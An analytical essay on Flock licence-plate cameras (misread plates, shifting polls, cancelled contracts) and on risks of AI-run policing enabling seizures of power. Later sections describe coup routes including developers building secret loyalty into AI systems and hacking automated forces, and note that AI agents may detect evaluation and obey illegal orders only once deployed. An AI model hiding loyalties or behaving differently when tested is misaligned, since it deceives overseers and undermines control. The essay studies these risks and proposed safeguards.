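The police department in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and vehicles linked to serious crimes, and found that 1,011 of them (71%) came from misread plates. That is a percentage of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras photographed.

A very accurate reader could produce the same result, because few cars are wanted. Suppose a million cars pass, 40 of them are on the hotlist, and the system flags all 40. If it also wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the other cars, it will send about 100 false alerts, and 71% of its alerts will be wrong. Governments have difficulty finding rare political threats for the same reason.

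Some of Roseville's errors were easier to avoid than this. The software kept reading a 9 as an 8 on one innocent driver's plate and mistaking the car for a stolen one, according to Carscoops (2026). Flock replied that Roseville used older equipment and had asked for the cameras to be mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends.

A better plate reader would not prevent every false alert. 404 Media reports that in two months of 2025 the LAPD received 161 alerts in which the camera had matched the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. Out-of-date hotlists may explain some. According to an explanation quoted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026), Flock also sends alerts for partial matches because police sometimes start with only part of a plate.

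None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because staff must compare the picture with the hotlist and officers must then check the plate on the car. Such checks failed in Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, when a camera misread a 7 as a 2 and flagged a man's truck as stolen. A police dog attacked him and officers wrongly arrested him, and he later received $35,000, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

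### From support to opposition

In 2025, most respondents to a YouGov survey supported plate readers. In a 2026 YouGov poll of 20,000 people for the *Washington Post*, 46% opposed having the cameras in their community and 38% supported it, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*.

Most other polls also found more opponents than supporters, but CivicScience, a polling company, found more supporters. The figures below include those from the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* and Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026).

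| Poll | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,000 people | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute | 1,435 adults | 35% | 54% |
| Navigator Research | 1,000 registered voters | about 30% | about 53% |
| CivicScience | US adults | 43% | 36% |

The results differ partly because the pollsters asked different questions of different samples. The National Policing Institute, for example, surveyed internet volunteers and weighted the sample to match the population by age, sex and race. Support was 78% in a survey by the camera maker Hanwha Vision, though nearly half of those supporters wanted strict rules, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?*. The YouGov survey is the best evidence of a change because it compares results from the same pollster a year apart.

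Public support for the cameras depends heavily on how police use them. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88% accepted using them to find missing children, but only 18% to monitor protests. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) reports that most respondents opposed the cameras, but about 60% would keep existing programmes, mostly with new restrictions. Reading an argument for or against the cameras moved opinion by less than five percentage points, but 57.5% said they would become more supportive if their police adopted the safeguards respondents had chosen, such as independent audits.

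People who think their police are fair were less likely to oppose the cameras, as we would expect from Tyler's theory. But 32% of those who ranked their local police in the top third for fairness and respect still opposed them. People may object to other agencies being able to search the pictures even if they trust their local police.

The opposition recorded in polls doesn't explain the attacks by itself, since almost everyone who opposes the cameras doesn't damage them. The vandals may also have different concerns from the wider public. In Navigator's poll, the most common worries were that the cameras collect information on innocent people, collect it without consent and let the government track people's daily movements. About a third of respondents put each of these among their top three concerns, and about a quarter chose stalking.

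### The case for the cameras

Flock's cameras have helped police solve serious crimes. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, in December 2025, investigators had little more than a description of a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched the city's network of more than 70 Flock cameras and found the car had passed them 14 times since the start of the month. The pictures showed its plate number, which led police to a car rental and then, less than a week after the shooting, to a storage unit in New Hampshire. The suspect had killed himself before they reached him.

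Flock says it helped police find more than 10,000 missing people in 2025 and supported about a million investigations (Zahn, 2026, *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse*). It is unclear how many of those people police would have found anyway. Flock has also claimed, based on a study by its own employees, to be instrumental in solving 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the two academics who oversaw that study has since told 404 Media that he would have done it very differently. He has also changed his research plans because police records on Flock are too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

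Anderson mentions a preliminary study that suggests the cameras deter car theft. This is plausible because owners usually know the plate number of a stolen car, and every camera the car passes can detect it. But thieves could change the plates, or they could move to towns without cameras, in which case a fall in thefts near the cameras would overstate the benefit to the country. If police recover more stolen cars, owners may have less reason to go after thieves themselves, but theft and recovery figures don't measure vigilantism.

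Going without cameras can also have drawbacks. Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract in June 2025. In May 2026 its mayor said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner.

### Cancelled contracts and new limits

Local governments ended 82 Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period, according to Gioino. DeFlock counted 100 or more cities by August, but its total includes cities that used other companies' cameras or only switched their cameras off. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Gioino that the company was still gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them.

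The LAPD let its contract with Flock expire in July 2026, citing "serious concerns" about privacy and civil liberties. It was also renegotiating the terms, and drafted a clause to stop companies from using the city's data to train AI, so it may have objected to Flock's terms more than to plate readers. Denver dropped Flock in February but hired a rival, Axon, to run its plate readers under new rules on storing data and sharing it with federal authorities.

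State politicians in both parties have responded too. At the end of August, Florida's transport department stopped local police from putting plate readers on state highways, and the Republican governor of Texas paused state funding for Flock cameras. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor said he would welcome a bipartisan bill to ban them. Washington State had already passed a privacy law, after which Spokane County switched off nearly 100 cameras. But President Trump has said he likes the cameras, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

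The cancellations continued into the autumn. In November, Providence's council voted 10–4 to advance a ban on Flock cameras, less than a year after the cameras helped identify the Brown University gunman's car. More California cities dropped Flock that month, while the sheriff of Harris County, Texas, kept the cameras but added annual audits, according to DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a campaign newsletter.

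Flock announced its own changes on 13 August. It required all customers to use software that detects misuse, and said it would cut off officers who appeared to be abusing the system. It also reduced its recommended storage period from 30 days to seven, except for evidence in active cases. Customers can still choose a longer period.

The shorter retention period would make it harder to reconstruct months of someone's movements. Police would lose fairly little, since Flock says more than 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. But it would hardly hinder an officer who looks up his ex-wife every day. The misuse-detection software is more likely to stop him, if his department acts on its warnings.

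There is little sign that these changes reduced the attacks. DeFlock immediately rejected them, demanding "No guardrails" and the removal of the cameras. Three weeks later, Whittaker was still describing near-daily destruction. But it may be too early to judge, because the seven-day standard does not take effect until January 2027. A test would also need a reliable count of attacks before and after the change.

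Removing the cameras stops attacks on them, but it may teach vandals that sabotage works. In August, Winona, Minnesota, decided not to replace stolen cameras. A month later, police in Crystal removed all of their cameras after the lawful protest with the sign. It is unclear why officials changed their minds in either case, since at least ten other Minnesota authorities cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts between June and September.

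### Injuries and other targets

Anderson, Gioino and Zahn describe attacks on equipment across the country and mention no injuries to repair crews, officers or bystanders. They could have missed local incidents, and people who shoot at a camera or drive into its pole could easily hurt someone. But the attacks they describe are property crimes, and police caused the injury in Toledo.

Anger at Flock overlaps with wider hostility to the AI industry. Axios describes the cameras as a new target of populist feeling against technology, alongside data centres. Whittaker sees a connection with a general dislike of AI and Silicon Valley. This similarity in mood doesn't establish that the people who damage cameras have gone on to attack data centres or people who work for AI companies.

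Axon, Motorola and others sell similar plate readers but have largely escaped public anger, and some are now trying to win Flock's customers, according to WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Vandals may simply attack the cameras they recognise, since Flock's are the most common and have distinctive solar panels. Cities that switch to a rival, as Denver did, could help to show whether vandals object to plate readers in general or to Flock in particular. If they leave the new cameras alone, much of the anger was probably about Flock.

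## Police forces run by AI and the concentration of power

Flock's cameras can find a car, but a human officer still has to stop it and may decide not to. A fully automated police force, which no country has, would remove that officer. Several legal scholars and AI researchers worry about a force in which machines detect offences, decide how to respond and make the arrests, all under the command of a few people.

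Existing police robots do much less than an AI-run police force would. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese robots that patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people and follow anyone they recognise until officers arrive. Others knock suspects over or fire nets at them. New York has deployed robot dogs and a 400-pound, cone-shaped patrol robot.

### Fewer officers and fewer refusals

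Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that automated enforcement helps would-be autocrats in three ways. First, they need fewer people. A commander who wants to dominate a town or a country has to persuade many officers to go along with him. If machines did most of the officers' work, he would have to persuade only the people who control the machines, and in the extreme case he could act alone.

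Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, any of whom could stop it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it passes through only two officers, it gets through 81% of the time. Real officers watch each other, so one refusal may encourage more, but an order that passes through more officers still has more chances to be stopped.

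An automated force would also need programmers, repair crews and data centre staff, whom Tokson doesn't count. They could refuse to help too, though they would be far from the scene and might not find out what the machines were doing until afterwards.

Soldiers in a democracy are often reluctant to fire on peaceful protesters, but Tokson expects automated systems to "do as ordered". Human employees can also leak evidence of abuses, so full automation would remove potential whistleblowers.

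*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because these states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI agents can only simulate. But a ruler may not care whether his robots feel loyal, as long as they obey. Whether they obey depends on how developers build them and who can alter them later. Developers already train AI models to refuse some requests, so they can choose whether to build robots that obey every order.

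Cameras, drones and robots could give a government the deterrent power of an enormous police force without paying its wages. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

Cheap surveillance could also give police grounds to arrest almost anyone, because most people sometimes speed or jaywalk. Tokson warns that a government could use this discretion against its critics. Each arrest might be lawful on its own, and so not appear in a count of extra-legal violence. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also legalise whatever his AI police did, so that even killings by the state would not count as extra-legal.

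### Soldiers and police in Seoul

Tokson's main example of human restraint comes from South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Legislators and their staff barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, and he pulled it free and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down. The Assembly voted against martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration.

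Refusals away from the cameras may have mattered more. The troops' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. According to ICONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, he refused three times, beginning at 22:46, because nobody would explain clearly what the flights were for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, had orders to bring out the lawmakers but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.

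The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said he had received an order to drag lawmakers out and had not passed it on. OPB's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024) quotes his explanation that the order was clearly illegal and that the people who carried it out would face legal responsibility later. This is Becker's account of deterrence applied to the enforcers. Automation would remove this deterrent because robots can't be imprisoned. The person commanding the robots could still fear punishment, but presumably expects to win.

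Memory also played a part. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that the paratroopers had grown up learning about military rule. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) stresses the memory of Gwangju, where the army killed pro-democracy protesters in 1980. But the soldiers who killed those protesters were human too, as were the Iranian forces that fired on crowds in January 2026. Human enforcers sometimes refuse orders, depending on what they believe and what they expect to happen to them.

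Even in Seoul, many obeyed Yoon's orders. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the national police chief had carried them out while knowing they were unlawful, Newsday reports. Kwak had withheld one order but obeyed others, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Four other commanders received 10 to 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

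The operation itself also helps explain why there was no shooting, so robots with the same orders might not have fired either. The court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 (he has appealed) took into account efforts to limit live ammunition and direct physical force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

They would probably have cleared the building, though. Won (2025) writes in *Testing Democratic Resilience* that soldiers and police carried out the illegal orders "half-heartedly" and that some actively resisted. A soldier can obstruct a coup by walking slowly or failing to find the right door, even if he lacks the courage to refuse an order. Designers might build a machine that refuses illegal orders, but they seem unlikely to build one that deliberately carries them out slowly or badly.

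### Routes to a seizure of power

This restraint on government could weaken without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that security forces tie a government to its people in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat its soldiers and police, or the people they come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. States have ordinary reasons to automate these forces, such as saving money and keeping up with foreign rivals, and doing so would weaken both ties.

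Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to reduce governments' dependence on taxpayers. They compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, where rulers can buy the support of elites and the army and give less attention to everyone else. The comparison isn't conclusive, because oil-rich Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. A country that automates its police while its courts and elections still work might keep those institutions too.

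Forethought's report on deliberate seizures of power assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and that robots can replace soldiers. It identifies four ways someone might use military AI to stage a coup, all of which could also apply to a heavily armed automated police force.

| Route | How it would work | Rule that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|
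| Flawed command structure | The machines obey one leader even when his orders are illegal | No single person can command enough machines to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A developer builds in hidden obedience to himself, and his AI systems pass it on to their successors | Governments use AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | Someone with far better cyber tools seizes or disables many machines at once | Defenders use the best cyber tools to secure critical systems before wide deployment |
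| Secret build-out | Someone uses automated research and factories to create a private force | Governments closely oversee the development of AI-designed weapons |

The command route needs the least new technology. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes robots into service during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots could then obey an illegal order from the head of state.

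*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a successful cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's weapons, whereas a bomb destroys them. Someone with no public office and no followers could in principle take over a police force run by AI by hacking it.

Someone plotting a coup wouldn't need to control all of a country's soldiers and police. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces failed to intervene. But a human army could stop an automated police force from taking over if its soldiers were willing to fight. The danger would be much greater if a government automated both the army and the police.

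### Laws that nobody can break

An AI policing system powerful enough to suppress all private violence could also suppress resistance that most people would consider justified. For example, software that identifies the members of a lynch mob can also identify people who hide refugees from a dictator.

The problem extends to nonviolent lawbreaking. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) borrows the term "perfect enforcement" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain to describe a scenario in which AI agents detect and punish even the most minor offences. He fears that this would end civil disobedience, the deliberate breaking of a law in protest. It could also block legal reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before they could make their case in court.

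Perfect detection alone wouldn't necessarily end civil disobedience. Protesters who break a law openly often expect arrest, and American civil rights activists sometimes tried to fill the jails. But they needed to act first and explain themselves afterwards. A system that prevented a sit-in, or policed the online conversations used to plan it, would damage civil disobedience far more than one that fined the protesters the next day. Secret resistance is more vulnerable to detection, because a family hiding a fugitive fails as soon as he is found.

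In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney argue that surveillance can hold back social change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, which Schneier and Penney argue was possible only because a counterculture had room to experiment. If surveillance had frightened people in that counterculture into conforming, others would have had less chance to change their minds.

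But lax enforcement can also keep a bad law in force, because people tolerate rules they can safely break, as French drivers did before speed cameras. If police had caught every marijuana smoker in the 1970s, including the children of politicians, legislators might have legalised the drug sooner. The same reasoning is much less reassuring for gay people, who were so few and so unpopular that perfect enforcement might have crushed them. Schneier and Penney's argument is therefore strongest for minorities that can't win a vote.

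### Popular force as a check on rulers

The more private force restrains rulers now, the more a country would lose by suppressing it. One theory of democracy gives that force a central role. According to this theory, a small elite could rule everyone else when armoured horsemen dominated warfare, but guns made large armies of ordinary men decisive, so rulers had to bargain with them. If robots became decisive instead, rulers would no longer need to bargain.

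The history fits this theory only loosely. Pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, but mass democracy came centuries later. The number of fighters may also have mattered less than their skill and wealth. Ancient Athens relied on heavy infantry who could afford their own armour and on trained rowers for its warships, and both groups gained political rights. In this version of the theory, democracy depends on whether rulers need the cooperation of a large group that can organise itself, which could include engineers as well as riflemen.

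Another objection is that defeating people is easier than governing them. Insurgents have worn down much stronger armies, and robots may be no better than foreign troops at persuading a hostile population to cooperate. Saboteurs could stop a ruler from using mines, factories and power lines unless he was willing to kill or expel the people living nearby. He would still have to delegate, choose a successor and get honest advice from frightened subordinates.

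Automated police would let a ruler manage with very little cooperation only if the economy were automated too. If human workers still run the power stations and hospitals, they can strike, and police robots can't necessarily do a surgeon's job. The argument that a ruler might need very little cooperation is usually made about one with automated mines and factories, who could guard the sites that mattered and ignore everyone else.

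Evidence from past uprisings also suggests that violence isn't the main source of popular power. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Movements may choose peaceful methods when the government already looks weak, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

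Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference partly to the number of participants. Peaceful campaigns attract more people, and a larger crowd is more likely to include a soldier's relatives or neighbours. Campaigns are considerably more likely to succeed when soldiers and police defect or refuse to act. Automated forces have no relatives in the crowd, so they would weaken peaceful movements by removing a source of their success.

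Resistance campaigns had begun to succeed less often well before anyone could automate a police force. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to movements that relied too heavily on street demonstrations and neglected strikes. Strikes would also be the hardest method for automated police to defeat, at least while the economy needs human workers.

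These figures make the dilemma less severe, because a country could give up much private violence without losing its best means of resisting a tyrant, if people remained free to march, strike and refuse to cooperate. But the same cameras and robots could also stop them from doing those things.

### The people vigilantes harm

The strongest argument for automated enforcement is that it could protect people who are already in danger from mobs. Mob victims get no lawyer and no appeal, and some, like the two brothers in Sialkot, have done nothing wrong. A philosophical defence of the right to resist tyrants would be little comfort to them, because the mobs that killed them were not resisting a tyrant.

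Private force often serves the powerful. Officials in several countries have tolerated or hired vigilantes, and crowds can attack the institutions that restrain a ruler. After a South Korean judge extended Yoon's detention, hundreds of Yoon's supporters broke into the court building, smashed furniture and searched for the judge, as Won recounts. A police force able to stop them at the door would have protected the country's democracy.

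Automation might also reduce violence by the police, since a robot doesn't have to shoot anyone in self-defense. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI-run states could have less crime and low-level corruption. Tokson concedes that surveillance may reduce bloodshed by stopping conflicts before they start, though he adds that it would do so by entrenching autocrats.

Automated police could end mob killings and still cause more deaths than they prevent if they made state massacres more likely. Suppose they ended all mob killings in a country like South Africa, saving about two lives a day, or 730 a year, but also raised the risk of a massacre like Iran's in January 2026. If such a massacre killed 30,000 people, near the top of the estimates for Iran, an added risk of 2.4% a year would cancel out the benefit. At the Iranian government's figure of 3,117 deaths, the added risk would have to be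 23% a year. Nobody knows how much automated police would raise the risk. This rough calculation also leaves out the loss of freedom under a dictator so secure that he rarely needs to kill anyone.

But a state may not need a perfect system to save most of those 730 people, since even Wilke's simple alarms seem to have made some residents less willing to join a mob. Identifying attackers after a killing requires much less power than preventing every crime. Enforcing the law in the last few percent of cases might create most of the political danger and few of the benefits, though no study has tested this.

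### Human command, warrants and civilian boards

Most proposed limits are meant to allow some of these benefits without giving anyone control of an obedient army. The most direct is human command of force. Tokson would never let a robot use deadly force to defend itself, and would normally require a human operator to direct such force even when the robot was protecting someone else. For military systems, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes making a named officer accountable for each function that AI performs. Clear responsibility would restore some of the fear of prison that Kwak described.

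This limit addresses unlawful force by enforcers but does almost nothing about vigilantes. It is also weaker than it sounds, because an operator in a distant control room never has to face a woman asking whether he is ashamed. A ruler who needs only 20 operators can pick the 20 most obedient people in the country, but he couldn't be that selective with 100,000 police officers. The limit also causes delay, which could be fatal to someone surrounded by a mob. An autocrat might not need deadly force at all if his robots could arrest everyone who opposed him, so Tokson also wants strict limits on non-deadly force.

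*Warrants* restrict what enforcers can look for. Tokson favours judicial oversight of AI camera networks, but under a looser standard than individual warrants usually require. Police could search recordings after someone reported a crime, and only for places or people obviously connected to it. Courts or legislatures might limit these searches to serious crimes and forbid the AI to generate its own crime reports.

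Such rules would make it harder for officers to stalk former partners or for rulers to track critics. They might also reduce attacks on cameras, if drivers believed that police followed them. But the rules could also protect vigilantes. In Indonesia, officers discourage victims' families from pressing charges, and a system that had to wait for a report would not change that. An exception for killings and serious assaults would avoid much of the problem, but it would let the system watch for violence all the time.

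A warrant can also cover many people. A geofence warrant makes a technology company search every user's location data to identify possible suspects. In 2026 the US Supreme Court heard its first case on whether these warrants violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Trump administration's framework for AI legislation, published a month earlier, does not mention the amendment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026).

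*Civilian boards* would let residents decide which crimes AI systems may police, review complaints and reject whole programmes. A board might decide that cameras should look for stolen cars but ignore jaywalking. Of the limits on AI policing, these boards are the most likely to reduce resistance to enforcement, since many Americans said they would support plate readers more if police adopted the safeguards they had chosen.

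Where most residents approve of beating thieves, a board that represents them faithfully might also tell the system to ignore lynchings, especially if the victims belonged to an unpopular minority. Boards therefore need some duties they can't vote away, such as investigating every killing. They would also have little power over a national government that could search local data without their consent, as hundreds of unauthorised agencies did in Pflugerville. These problems are more serious than the direct demands of running a board, which are mostly time and the expertise to understand what it is approving.

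### Divided control and AI that refuses orders

Divided control is the main defence against a seizure of power. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI should pass through several officials or require their joint approval, possibly with a judicial veto. How often this would block lawful orders depends on how many officials have to agree. Suppose each official decides independently, approving an illegal order 20% of the time and blocking a lawful one 5% of the time.

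| Who must approve | Illegal orders that get through | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14% |

Requiring all three officials to approve an order stops nearly every illegal order but blocks one lawful order in seven, and some of those might be orders to rescue people. Requiring two of the three to approve stops more illegal orders and blocks fewer lawful ones than relying on one official. But if the president appoints all three and they think alike, the share of illegal orders approved under either rule rises back towards the single official's 20%.

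Dividing the machines themselves can fail in a similar way. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery. Suppose a country has two automated police forces, each able to stop the other from taking over. If both install updates from the same company, a plotter needs to control only that company. Mathematicians call a set that contains at least one part of every path a "hitting set", and the smallest one here contains only the company.

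Kolt raises a related concern that many government systems may run on the same few models. An AI police officer and the AI judge that is supposed to check it could then share the same faults. Using several developers reduces this risk, but it costs more, and rival systems may fail to share information about a mob that crosses from one district to another.

*AI that refuses unlawful orders* would be designed to act with Colonel Kim's caution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that designing AI systems to obey the law could help prevent people from using them to subvert democratic institutions. Forethought also wants AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone give an AI system a secret loyalty. If such a system worked, it could address every kind of extra-legal violence by enforcers and refuse an order to ignore a lynching.

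But deciding what is unlawful can be very hard. The South Korean constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and a court took more than 14 months to convict Yoon of insurrection. People still disagree about whether Colonel Cho refused illegal orders. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that the defence ministry decorated him for doing so. In August 2026, prosecutors indicted him for his part in deploying the troops and said his conduct could not count as a refusal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. A police robot would have to judge such an order within minutes.

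Testing would be difficult too. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, so a system might refuse illegal orders in a test and obey them once deployed. Law-following AI also offers little protection against a ruler who can change the law. Telling it to disobey unjust laws as well would give a machine the final say over the government, which few voters or generals would accept.

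A narrower rule might be more practical. Colonel Kim kept the helicopters out because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for, and he didn't have to decide whether martial law was constitutional. A machine could likewise refuse to move until a named official had stated the purpose of an order and the courts and the legislature had received a copy. A plotter could lie about the purpose, but the institutions he was trying to overthrow would then have a record of the lie.
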